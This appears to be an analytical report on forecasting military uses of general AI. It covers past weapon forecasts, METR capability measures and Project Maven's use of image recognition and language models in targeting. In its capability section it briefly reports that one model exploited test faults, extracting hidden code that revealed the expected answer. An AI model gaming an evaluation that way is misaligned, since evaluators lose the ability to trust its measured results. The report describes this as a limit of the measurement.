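# Forecasting the Military Uses of General AI from Today's Narrow Systems

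## What a forecast of military AI has to predict

Armed forces have used artificial intelligence since at least 1991, when American planners used it to schedule part of the build-up for the Gulf War. For a long time they mostly acquired a separate system for each job, such as scheduling transport or finding vehicles in aerial photographs. Since about 2024 they have added large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, and a single model can both summarise intelligence and draft orders. Several companies want to build a machine that matches or outdoes people at most intellectual work. Governments would like to know how such a machine would change war. Nobody can test one yet, so the evidence has to come from weaker systems, and it is easy to infer too much from it.

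Much of the trouble starts with loose wording. "AI will transform warfare" leaves open which AI, and what would count as a transformation.

### Four kinds of AI

*Narrow AI* is AI built or trained for one kind of task. The classic military example is DART, the Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool. According to Hedberg (2002), as American forces gathered in Saudi Arabia after Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990, Ted Kral, a manager at BBN Technologies, thought of a program to help plan the movement of troops and equipment from Europe. Engineers had a prototype in eight weeks. It checked a transport plan's feasibility fast enough for planners to change the plan and check it again.

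The same war produced ADANS, a scheduling system for the airlift. *Scheduling the Operation Desert Storm Airlift* reports that a typical mission took three days, involved seven or more airfields and cost $280,000, and that the Military Airlift Command averaged more than 100 missions a day. Neither program could interpret photographs or write text.

*General-purpose models* are today's large models, which people can use for many kinds of task without rebuilding them for each, though they fall short of human performance at some. The military example is a language model on a classified network. *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, from the War Department (the present administration's name for the Department of Defense), lists eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, that will supply AI for the department's networks at Impact Levels 6 and 7. Level 6 holds information classified up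 to secret, according to Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026). The AI's stated purposes are to combine data, give commanders a better picture of events and help them decide.

GenAI.mil, which gets more publicity, is a separate platform for unclassified work. Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026) relays the department's favourite example of its use, in which nine writers at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps produced a complete operations order for an exercise in six weeks. The job had traditionally taken a much larger staff six to nine months. The department is describing its own product, but the example does show the breadth of these models. The department also uses the platform's chatbots for logistics and routine administration.

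According to analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai, earlier American projects were separate from one another, but models, cloud computing and operational data are now connected on classified networks, where the military can keep upgrading them. This makes forecasting harder, because a model on a classified network may be replaced after a few months, whereas DART was a fixed system that forecasters could study.

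*General AI* matches capable people across most intellectual work. In September 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people may one day date its creation to about that time, and perhaps to his company's model GPT-6 Astra (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*). Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle environments, when it used OpenAI's own supporting software, and 62.7% with the neutral software that the organisers provide for every model. The organisers add that even a perfect score on closed puzzles would not prove general intelligence. It seems safest to treat general AI in military service as hypothetical, though current systems are close enough that serious people disagree about whether general AI already exists.

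*Superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds the best people at nearly all intellectual work, is entirely hypothetical, so every claim about its use in war is an inference from something else.

### Who decides, and when

How capable a system is and how much people let it decide are separate matters. A *decision-support system*, such as DART, sorts information or recommends actions while a person formally decides. An *autonomous weapon*, once someone activates it, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A munition that circles until it detects an enemy radar and then dives at it meets that definition with very little AI, while even a highly capable language model does not meet it if it drafts a strike plan for a colonel to sign.

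People can exercise control before, during and after a military operation. Beforehand, they choose the area, the hours and the permitted kinds of target, and they test the system. During the operation, they may approve each attack, or only watch and keep the power to call it off. Afterwards, they establish what the weapon struck, investigate mistakes, and change or withdraw the system. Control at one stage only partly makes up for a lack of it at another. If jamming cuts the radio link to a drone, nobody can control it during the attack, so human control depends on what people settled beforehand. A person who has a few seconds to approve each recommendation formally makes the decision but may have little influence over it.

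Companies have tried to set some limits in advance by contract. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wanted terms restricting their use for mass surveillance of American citizens and for fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused and insisted on use for "all lawful purposes" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). It then designated the company a supply chain risk, and the two went to court.

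### From a working drone to a won war

A military forecast can predict any of five things: what a system can technically do, whether an armed force will field it, how it will perform in combat, whether it will give an advantage over the enemy, and how the war will turn out. Each builds on the one before, and people move from predicting one to predicting the next without noticing.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a system for spotting tanks from the air finds 95% of them in tests and mistakes only 2% of other vehicles for tanks. It is then used over a road where 1,000 vehicles pass, 20 of them tanks. It flags 19 of the tanks and about 20 of the 980 cars and trucks, so roughly half of its alarms are false. A test is good evidence of technical capability only to the extent that it resembles the conditions of use, which here include how few of the vehicles are tanks.

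Predicting whether AI will be fielded requires different evidence: budgets, factory output, chip supply, training schedules and legal approval. For example, by September 2026 the Pentagon had moved about 90% of its classified work from Anthropic's models to those of other companies, according to Emil Michael, its head of research. A forecaster who knew only how good Claude was would have missed this, because the move followed a dispute over terms of use.

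In combat, crews are tired, there is smoke, and the enemy hangs netting over vehicles and jams the signal. Measuring how well the drone performs requires combat records that count misses as well as hits, and these are hard to get. Armies tend to publish films of successful strikes, which can't be used to calculate a success rate, however many there are.

Advantage is relative, so evidence about only one side cannot establish it. If both armies have the same anti-tank drone, both lose tanks, and the benefit may go to whichever is defending. If the enemy stops sending tanks forward, the drone has changed the battle even though it hits almost nothing. An analyst would have to compare losses and costs on both sides and watch how each adapts. The outcome of the war also depends on allies, money, industry and what each government will endure, so a side can destroy far more tanks than its enemy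 and still lose.

Confidence in a forecast should fall quickly as steps are added. If a forecaster gives each of the five steps an 80% chance, assuming the earlier steps went as predicted, the whole story has about a 33% chance (0.8⁵). That figure covers only this one story, and the side with the drone might win for other reasons.

DART does well on the early steps, since it worked and planners used it in a real deployment. There is less evidence for the later steps. Hedberg repeats a claim by Victor Reis, then director of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, that within months DART had paid back everything the agency had invested in AI over 30 years. As head of the agency that had spent the money, Reis was not a neutral judge. Even if he was right, his claim was about savings, not DART's effect on the war. The American-led coalition won that war, but we can't tell how much DART contributed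 because we can't observe the same war without it.

### Three kinds of ignorance

A forecaster may not know what a quantity will be but still know its likely range. Suppose long trials show that a drone has a 60% chance of hitting a tank, and an army launches 100 such drones. If each hit or miss is independent of the others, the expected number of hits is 60, with a standard deviation of about 5, and the total will nearly always lie between 50 and 70. A commander can plan around that range, but it depends heavily on the assumption of independence, because one flaw in the drones' shared software could make them all miss.

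Other unknowns are existing facts that somebody could find out but has not. For example, testing the drone on a captured inflatable decoy would show in an afternoon whether the enemy's decoys fool it, but calculation alone would not.

AI research has a current example of this kind of ignorance. In late 2026, four researchers from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's own work. They concluded that progress there was very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers had found most informative. Even the few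 people who have seen that evidence found that much of it had several plausible readings, and everyone else has to guess what the company's files contain.

Finally, nobody can predict an invention in full detail, because anyone who could describe it completely would already have invented it. Next year's countermeasure to the drone may be a device that no engineer has thought of. A forecaster can still say that some countermeasure will probably appear, since opponents usually look for one, but neither more trials nor better spies will help predict what it will be. The usual remedy is to keep some resources in reserve.

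All three kinds of uncertainty are present at every step of the chain, but in different proportions. The uncertainty in test results is mostly a known spread. Answers to questions about advantage and outcome depend much more on what the enemy is hiding and on what neither side has invented.

### How capable the models are in late 2026

The most cited measure of general-purpose models is METR's *time horizon*. METR measures the difficulty of a large set of tasks, mainly in software, by how long people take to do them, and then has models attempt the same tasks. A model's horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 50% of the time; a stricter version requires 80%. A four-hour horizon therefore refers to tasks that would take a person four hours, however long the model itself takes.

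In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Naam reads the chart as showing that the horizon at the 80% standard rose from a few seconds in early 2020 to four hours in early 2026, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on 20 November 2026. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing the news site The Information, the best models now complete tasks that would take a person about a working week, and that length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are second-hand, but they fit the earlier trend of doubling about every four months.

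METR acknowledges weaknesses in its horizon estimates. In the January 2026 version, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 long tasks. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited faults in the test more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how the testers treated these attempts to cheat.

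A more important limit for war is the kind of task. Developers can train a model intensively wherever a computer can check the answer, as in coding and mathematics. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added tasks requiring judgment for its November update, and the models did worse. In one example, the models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful. Military work includes both kinds of task. A computer can check whether a transport plan fits the available aircraft, which is the kind of problem DART handled in 1991. But a commander may learn only a week later, or never, whether an enemy column was a feint.

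Real work is also harder for AI agents than test tasks. *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents' success rate on OpenAI's own research rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. So agents at OpenAI succeed half the time on tasks of about three hours, far short of a working week. For an 80% success rate, Naam puts the task length at about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for vague or impossible assignments, and nine minutes at Google. He concludes that the famous charts badly overstate what AI can do. That seems fair as a statement about present usefulness, but OpenAI's success rates still at least doubled in seven months.

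Expert dates for general AI are correspondingly far apart. Brockman's is roughly now. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario *AI 2027*, expects an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, in 2027. The blogger thezvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a system that fully automates AI research in 2027 at somewhat under half, and would be surprised but not shocked to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. According to Mother Jones, the prevailing view among the people who worry most about such systems is that the extreme risks are more likely a few years away than a few months, and many of their premises remain hotly contested. Some of these dates differ only because they refer to different milestones. Forecasters also sometimes underestimate progress. A METR employee published predictions for 2026 in January, and wrote a month later in *i underestimated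 ai capabilities again* (2026) that those for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

A rough calculation shows how honest forecasters can disagree by years. It uses a task that would take a person a working year, about 2,000 hours, as a convenient marker rather than a definition of general AI. If models start from a horizon of 40 hours that doubles every 3.6 months, they would reach the marker in the middle of 2028. If they start from the three hours that OpenAI's real work suggests, the same pace would get them there in the autumn of 2029. If that three-hour horizon doubles only once a year, they would get there in 2036. The companies could settle the dispute over the starting point by publishing more of their records. The future pace is harder to settle because it depends partly on research methods that nobody has invented yet.

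## How the 1990s forecasts of weapons for 2020 turned out

Nobody can score a forecast about general AI in war yet, but many older forecasts of military technology can now be checked. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American officers and analysts wrote extensively about what armies would be using in 2020. In *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, Kott and Perconti (2018) checked how much of it had come true. Kott was then chief scientist of the US Army Research Laboratory, and Perconti was its director. They put the average accuracy at 76%, which is surprisingly good for predictions made so far ahead. But the figure covers only technical capability, the first of the five things a military forecast can predict, and it depends heavily on what they counted as coming true.

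### The 81 statements

Kott and Perconti searched works published between 1990 and 2000 for predictions about 2020, and dropped those too vague to check. That left five sources: a magazine article, a think-tank report, a book by the defence analyst Michael O'Hanlon, the findings of an Army project called Army After Next, and a thriller. Ralph Peters, who wrote the thriller, was an Army intelligence officer at the time, and Kott and Perconti suspect this explains the "uncanny accuracy" of some of his inventions.

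From these sources they extracted 81 statements about technology, for example that a robotic ground vehicle would serve as a scout. They left out nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, questions of strategy, purely naval or air systems, and anything too secret to judge from public information. They also removed the forecasters' caveats, so a prediction that a weapon might be available by 2020 if research went well became a prediction that it would be available by 2020.

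Ten senior civilian scientists from the Army then judged the statements independently. They could skip subjects outside their expertise, and they made 637 judgments, at least four for every statement. A statement scored 1 if it was entirely true, 0 if it was not true at all, and in between if it was partly true. Where the judges disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view instead of the average and gave extra weight to the judges who knew the field best.

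To decide whether a forecast had come true, Kott and Perconti used *technology readiness levels*, a nine-step scale the US Department of Defense uses to rate how mature a technology is. At level 8, engineers have built the actual system and qualified it through tests and demonstrations. Level 9 also requires success in real missions. Kott and Perconti required only level 8, because whether a weapon is used in a real mission depends on politics as well as engineering. They also accepted a system that was on sale or in use, even experimentally. The system could be in any technologically developed country and could have arrived at any time up to 2020.

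| Kind of technology | Statements | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons aimed at targets in view (line of sight) | 9 | 0.50 |
| Weapons aimed at targets out of view | 12 | 0.75 |
| Protection | 3 | 0.67 |
| Vehicles, aircraft and other platforms | 19 | 0.66 |
| Cyber and electronic warfare | 8 | 0.94 |
| Sensing and information collection | 14 | 0.95 |
| Command and control | 16 | 0.81 |

The 81 statements scored 0.76 on average. Kott and Perconti also give two higher figures. If a statement counts as correct when it was at least half true, 66 of the 81 (81%) were correct. If it counts as correct when it pointed to a line of research that has advanced and is still funded, at least 72 (89%) were correct. The last measure seems too generous to be of much use, because a forecast can count as correct even if the weapon still doesn't exist after thirty years, as long as research on it is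 funded.

### Why forecasts of information technology did better

The 43 forecasts about physical technologies (the top four rows of the table) averaged 0.65, while the 38 about information technologies (the bottom three) averaged 0.87. To test whether luck could explain the gap, Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as valid if it scored at least 0.5. By that standard, 30 of the 43 physical forecasts (70%) and 36 of the 38 information forecasts (95%) were valid.

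They then applied a chi-squared test, assuming that the two kinds of technology are equally easy to forecast. Since 66 of the 81 forecasts were valid overall, one would then expect about 35 valid forecasts in the physical group and 31 in the information group. The actual counts were 30 and 36. The test adds up (O − E)²/E for the valid and invalid forecasts in each group, where O is the observed count and E is the expected count. The total is about 8.3, or 8.2 after a small correction for sample size. If the two kinds were equally easy to forecast, a total at least that large would occur only about four times in a thousand. Under a stricter standard, which requires a forecast to score above 0.5, the valid counts fall to 27 of 43 in the physical group and 32 of 38 in the information group. The probability rises to 0.035, which is still under the customary limit of 0.05.

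The test is less conclusive than it looks, because it treats the 81 forecasts as independent. In one forecast, front-line troops use palm-sized drones to relay pictures. In another, a web of drones relays pictures of the whole battlefield, and in a third, every soldier has a camera on their helmet. All of these become possible once cameras and radio links are small and cheap, so the three forecasts will tend to be right or wrong together.

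The sorting is also debatable. Kott and Perconti put microwave weapons in the information group and automatic target recognition, which is mostly software, in the physical one. The low score for line-of-sight weapons is partly a product of how they built the list. Two exactly opposite forecasts average 0.5 whatever happens, and four of the category's nine statements form two nearly opposite pairs. In one pair, one author expected aircraft to carry electromagnetic guns and another expected that they would not. The other pair is a similar disagreement about lasers.

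Still, an older set of forecasts shows the same pattern. In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American research organisation, published a list of 100 innovations they considered very likely by the year 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had a panel of experts rate them. About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct. In each of the other eight fields, including defence, fewer than about half were correct. Albright suggests that computers and communication equipment were already getting steadily better and cheaper in 1967, so forecasters could extend the trend. Kott and Perconti think the reasons for the pattern are "far from obvious", but Albright's explanation fits their list too, since by the 1990s the same trends had run for another quarter of a century.

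Even a steady trend isn't always enough to predict which weapons will be developed. An article in War on the Rocks by one of the study's two authors presents a measure of the overall performance of direct-fire weapons, which are aimed at something the shooter can see. This measure has risen fairly regularly for 700 years, yet the forecasts for 2020 did worst in roughly this category. A planner may be able to use the trend to estimate how powerful such weapons will be in twenty years, but not whether the gain will come from a laser, an electromagnetic gun or a better shell. METR's time horizon has the same limitation. If it keeps rising, it gives some idea of how long a task AI models will manage in 2028, but very little idea of what an army will do with them.

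### Whether and when

Another well-known study seems to contradict this. In *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (2013), Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues found that technology forecasts succeeded about 38% of the time over horizons of up to ten years, and only 14% of the time beyond that. Kott and Perconti cite the 14% and note that their own figure is far higher.

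But the two studies measured different things. Fye and colleagues scored the predicted date, counting a forecast as a success if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's length on either side of the predicted year. Suppose a 1996 forecast said the Army would have a certain drone in 2020. The forecast looks 24 years ahead, so the drone has to appear within about seven years of 2020, between 2013 and 2027. If it appears in 2005, the forecast fails, whereas Kott and Perconti would call it entirely true because the drone existed by 2020. If it appears in 2022, the forecast succeeds under Fye and colleagues' rule, but Kott and Perconti would not call it entirely true. According to Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues also removed horizons of more than 20 years as outliers, so the 14% doesn't describe forecasts as long as those for 2020. Kott and Perconti didn't publish the year in which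 each technology arrived, so nobody can rescore their list by Fye and colleagues' rule.

Fye and colleagues did their work as part of a series that the Tauri Group, a consultancy, began for the Pentagon. They found that experts did best at predicting whether something would happen, while methods that extended numerical trends did best at predicting when. Forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Those about computers and robots were again more accurate than the rest, but the researchers could not tell why from the data. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), the consultancy enlarged the sample in 2012 from 310 checked forecasts to 1,055, and again found that forecasts were more accurate when they relied on trend data rather than opinion and when they looked less far ahead.

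Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, continued the series with 435 checked forecasts, all looking at least ten years ahead, on subjects from population to energy. In this group the longer forecasts were no worse than the shorter ones. Mullins recorded separately whether an event happened at all and whether it happened near the predicted date. In Mullins's example, a forecast that flying cars would exist by 2010 came true because somebody had built one, but a forecast that they would be commonplace by then did not. Kott and Perconti's rule tests for existence, so a single qualified prototype anywhere in the developed world is enough.

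For AI, the difference between whether a forecast comes true and when it does matters a great deal. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys AI experts and people with a strong record in forecasting, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. The METR employee whose predictions for 2026 looked too conservative within a month made the same kind of mistake. These are errors of timing, and a test that checks only whether a technology exists by a certain year can't detect them. Suppose an expert says in 2026 that general AI will exist by 2050, and it arrives in 2030. The forecast would be perfect under Kott and Perconti's rule but would fail under the rule of Fye and colleagues. A defence ministry that had planned around 2050 would also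 consider it a failure.

Forecasts of AI can err on the early side too, since practical use lags behind test scores.

### How hard were the predictions?

A forecaster can get a high score by predicting easy things. The list for 2020 includes the statement that computers will be widely used on the battlefield, which was an easy prediction in the late 1990s. It also includes O'Hanlon's prediction that satellites and aircraft like JSTARS would track enemy forces. JSTARS, an American radar aircraft, had already tracked Iraqi vehicles in 1991. Both statements belong to the information group, so part of that group's lead may come from easier questions rather than a more predictable technology. Testing this would require a comparison, such as guesses by ordinary educated people in the 1990s about the same 81 statements, but nobody collected any.

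Removing the caveats also makes forecasts harder to judge, because getting half of them right is a good result for a forecaster who claimed 50% confidence and a terrible one for a forecaster who claimed 90%. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, reports that Albright's eight judges found about 45% of Kahn and Wiener's 100 forecasts accurate. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates behind the list. They also printed a second list of 25 less likely innovations, which they called even-money bets "give or take a factor of five". That means odds of at most five to one in favour, or 83%, so they must have given the main list better odds still. Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident.

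Nobody can run the same check on the forecasts for 2020, because Kott and Perconti turned every "might" into a "will". O'Hanlon discussed his uncertainties at length, but this rewording made cautious forecasts indistinguishable from reckless ones.

Muehlhauser later looked for better evidence on how far Open Philanthropy could trust long-range forecasts. His report, *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, lists the studies by Kott and Perconti, Fye and colleagues, and Albright, and finds that they all share many of the same faults: vague wording, no stated probabilities and no baseline. He concludes that it is difficult to learn much of value from such exercises. That seems a little too gloomy, because two panels, looking at lists written about thirty years apart, both found that information technology was easier to forecast than most other things. But he is right that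 we can't learn much from the 76% about how skilful the forecasters were.

### What the list leaves out

Kott and Perconti acknowledge a more serious gap in their study, which is that they checked how many of the predicted technologies appeared, but not how many of the technologies that appeared had been predicted. An *unforecast development*, a technology or use that arrived although the forecasts did not mention it, therefore can't lower the score. A score of 76% on 81 statements amounts to about 62 correct predictions. That would cover most of the important military technologies that appeared in those decades if there were 80, but only about a fifth if there were 300. Nobody has counted them, and doing so would be hard because people would have to agree on which technologies were important and what counts as one technology. Kott and Perconti consider a missed technology just as serious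 as a false prediction, since a country that fails to foresee a weapon may first encounter it in the hands of an enemy.

The list is at least long enough to check for AI. Several entries describe machines that recognise things: a gun that finds its own target and fires, a sensor that identifies targets without help, an unmanned tank, and swarms of armed drones that destroy large numbers of ground targets. The drone forecast came years before small drones became central to the war in Ukraine. Today all of these would be called narrow systems. No statement on the list describes a single machine that can summarise a report, write a computer program and draft an operations order.

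The magazine article came closest to describing a general-purpose model. It predicted that computers would process vast stores of information and assemble them into a single picture of the battlefield, which is close to what the War Department now wants from the language models on its classified networks. The forecasters foresaw this job, but not that a machine trained largely on ordinary text would do it, along with many other jobs. They also predicted computer viruses that adapt and destroy distant machines, but not an AI agent that finds the weaknesses by itself.

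A planner who had used the list to prepare for the decade after 2020 would have found nothing in it about general-purpose models. It would be unfair to call this a failure, because the forecasts were about 2020, some four years before armed forces began to add large language models. The 81 statements are also a selection, so one of the five authors may have written something vaguer about thinking machines that Kott and Perconti left out.

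*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026) retells an example from Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy secretary of defence, that may explain why such things are hard to see. The most important military uses of electricity were radio, radar, satellites and everything else that runs on current, rather than electrocuting enemy soldiers. People first imagine direct, obvious uses for a new technology, but the most important uses often depend on other inventions that don't exist yet. A technology with many uses, such as electricity or a general-purpose model, has more of these than a better mortar shell does.

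### From a working weapon to a useful one

The same article compares promises that American officials and companies made about new weapons with what happened, and this record is much less flattering. In 1966 the Secretary of the Army said of a missile defence system that "all major engineering problems have been solved". The Army opened a single site in 1975 and closed it within months because of the cost and doubts that it could stop a large attack. Kahn and Wiener shared the optimism of the time. Their 1967 list included cheap and reasonably effective ground-based missile defence, which Albright's judges placed among the four worst of the hundred forecasts, along with human hibernation.

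Later cases followed the same pattern. The US Navy spent about $500 million over fifteen years on a rail gun, which fires shells by electromagnetic force, before cancelling it in 2021. The gun fired at enormous speed, but its barrel wore out quickly and ships could not supply enough power. The Air Force had high hopes for a laser mounted in a Boeing 747, meant to shoot down missiles soon after launch. A former Secretary of the Air Force thought it might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. Robert Gates, as Secretary of Defense, pointed out that a fleet of these airliners would have to circle slowly inside enemy airspace. A forecast of such an aircraft was more or less right about its existence but wrong about its usefulness.

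Part of the reason is psychological. Planners imagine the best case and forget how long the last project took. But some of the optimism is deliberate, since a manager who is frank about a weapon's problems may lose its budget to a rival programme. Peters was writing a novel and had no budget to defend. The same incentives apply to AI, and companies that sell AI to the military have an interest in bold forecasts.

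These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the article selects technologies that people had loudly called revolutionary. They also don't really conflict with Kott and Perconti's result, because predicting that a technology will exist in twenty-five years is much easier than predicting that it will succeed in five. The article endorses Amara's law, a futurist's maxim that people overestimate a technology's effects in the short run and underestimate them in the long run. GPS is a good example. In 1977 government auditors complained that nobody had formally established a need for it, and in 1991 a soldier's receiver weighed eight kilograms. Now the American military worries that it depends on GPS too much.

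A system that works in tests may still fail against an opponent who tries to fool it. Engineers trained one military recognition system on how people walk and move. According to the article, a squad of marines got past it by hiding under cardboard boxes, carrying a small tree in front of them, and turning somersaults for more than 1,000 feet. The list for 2020 includes an unmanned sensor that recognises targets, and such a sensor might well count as a success under Kott and Perconti's rule even if marines could fool it in these ways.

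An enemy can also remove a weapon's advantage by copying it. In the early 1970s the United States put several nuclear warheads on a single missile, each with its own target, and American policymakers assumed that the Soviet Union could not match this for a generation. The Soviets soon did, on larger missiles that carried more warheads. Each side could then destroy the other's land-based missiles with a fraction of its own, so both had a reason to strike first in a crisis. A correct prediction in 1965 that such missiles would exist would not have shown who would benefit from them.

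The NATO Defense College has published both a confident and a doubtful paper on military forecasting. Kott and Perconti (2025), in *How accurate is forecasting of military technologies?*, repeat their figure of 76% "or better" and recommend long-term forecasts as a guide for NATO's research spending. Connable (2026), in *Betting on blue*, argues that the alliance lacks an adequate base of evidence for forecasting land warfare, and so may be buying the wrong things even against Russia. Both can be right because they bear on different decisions. A research manager deciding whether to fund better sensors needs to know what engineers will be able to build, but choosing between sensors and artillery shells requires knowledge of how battles go, for which Connable recommends databases of past ground combat.

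There is even less evidence on how well people forecast the outcomes of wars. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who scored thousands of predictions by political experts, sees no evidence that they can foresee "anything ten years out beyond the excruciatingly obvious", such as that there will be conflicts. Muehlhauser found in Tetlock's published scores that accuracy fell less over the first five years than he had expected. But almost none of the ten-year forecasts, and none of the 25-year ones, had come due when Tetlock published in 2005.

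## Targeting software in Project Maven, from image recognition to language models

The forecasts for 2020 included machines that recognise targets, but none that could also read a report and answer questions about it. Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, started in 2017 with software that found objects in drone video. Late in 2024 the Pentagon began adding a language model. Maven is probably the best case for seeing what a general-purpose model adds to a narrow system, because its job stayed much the same. American forces have also used Maven in a large war.

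### Finding objects in drone video

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defence, created Maven with a memo in April 2017. American drones were filming more video than analysts could watch, and Work wanted software to review the footage first. Maven used computer vision, in which people label the objects in a large set of images and a program learns from these examples to draw boxes around similar objects in new images. By December 2017 the project had 150,000 labelled images and expected to have one million the following month. The program could detect a truck in an image, but it couldn't read written reports, such as one explaining whose truck it was.

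*Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, draws on a book by the journalist Katrina Manson to show that American forces had Maven's software in Iraq, Syria and Somalia by December 2017, only eight months after the memo. It also describes the 2019 American raid on the leader of Islamic State in the Syrian village of Barisha. During the raid, the software detected a vehicle that the people watching had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. According to the survivor, Barakat, the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. Two died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim. If his account is right, the software worked as intended in detecting the vehicle, but the detection didn't establish who was inside.

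Very little public data exists on the software's accuracy. Air Force Times cites Pentagon figures from 2024 showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30%. These figures are old and cover only object recognition, but they are the closest thing to a measured result available outside the military.

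### Joining the sources, then reading them

Google was an early contractor, but it left in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took on a larger role. Palantir built the Maven Smart System, which shows data from many sources on one screen. By 2024 the version at Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 sources, including satellite images, radar and the movements of friendly units. Yellow boxes mark possible targets, and blue boxes mark friendly forces or no-strike zones. In May 2024 the Pentagon signed a five-year contract to extend the system to thousands of users at five commands, as Albon (2024) reported in *Palantir wins contract to expand access to Project Maven AI tools*.

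Much of this work is ordinary data management. A radar track, a photograph and an intercepted radio call may all concern the same launcher, but they arrive in different formats from different agencies, and somebody has to match them. Army exercises suggest that matching them with software saves a great deal of time. In 2020 it took 743 minutes to go from spotting a tank in a satellite image to hitting it with a rocket, and later it took less than one minute. The Army also compared a targeting cell of 20 people using Maven with the roughly 2,000 who did similar work in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But the exercises did not include an enemy who hid from the satellites or shot back.

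The language model was Anthropic's Claude. A source familiar with its military use told CBS News, for *How the military is using AI in war*, that Claude's main task was to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and bring out relevant information faster than an analyst could. According to The New York Times (2026), Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. For example, if the image software finds several trucks beside a warehouse, a language model can find a report from two weeks earlier about a missile unit that hides in warehouses, and connect the two in a paragraph. This makes a new kind of error possible, because a language model can describe a false connection as fluently as a true one.

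It is unclear how much time the language model saved. Small Wars Journal's *Humanity's Last Order* (2026), an essay by James Lacey of the Marine Corps War College, credits Maven with making targeting five times faster and Claude with making it another ten times faster. Earlier press reports said that image recognition raised the number of targets from under 100 a day to about 1,000, and that language models then raised it to 5,000. Both versions imply a roughly fiftyfold gain overall, but they disagree about which technology contributed more. This suggests the figures are estimates passed from person to person rather than test results.

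A senior targeting officer gave a much smaller figure, estimating that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, a gain of less than threefold. All of these numbers could be roughly right, because software can propose targets much faster than an officer can decide on them.

### Who approves what

The Army divides targeting into six steps: identify a possible target, locate it, check that it is a lawful and valid target, rank it against the others, assign a weapon, and fire. In 2024 Maven could reportedly perform four of the six.

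The first two steps are the most automated. Image software marks the object, and the system attaches a position and any other reports about the same place. The check on lawfulness depends most on people. Maven can display a list of protected sites, but a person has to judge whether a building is still a barracks and whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive. The software then proposes a ranking, which the operator can change. It also recommends which aircraft and munitions to use, and the operator's work at this point can be very brief. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, summed up the selection of a target in a demonstration as "Left click, right click, left click." In the last step, a person gives the order to fire, which Maven can transmit directly to the weapon.

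So Maven is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. Claude's terms of use also required people to make any decision on a military target, according to CBS News. People formally make each decision, but how much thought they give it depends on how many decisions there are.

### The count in Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. According to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), they struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours with Maven's help.

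| Period | Targets struck | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| First 4 days | more than 2,000 | about 500 |
| First 19 days | more than 7,800 | about 410 |
| All 38 days of major combat | more than 13,000 | about 342 |
| Last 19 days, by subtraction | about 5,200 | about 274 |

UA.News's *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* quotes defence officials for the first of these. The count for 19 days comes from Central Command, as reported in Kurdistan24's *CENTCOM* (2026). General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, gave the total on 8 April, according to Newsmax's *Gen. Caine* (2026). More than 4,000 of the 13,000 were "dynamic" targets, which appeared during the fighting and American forces attacked at once.

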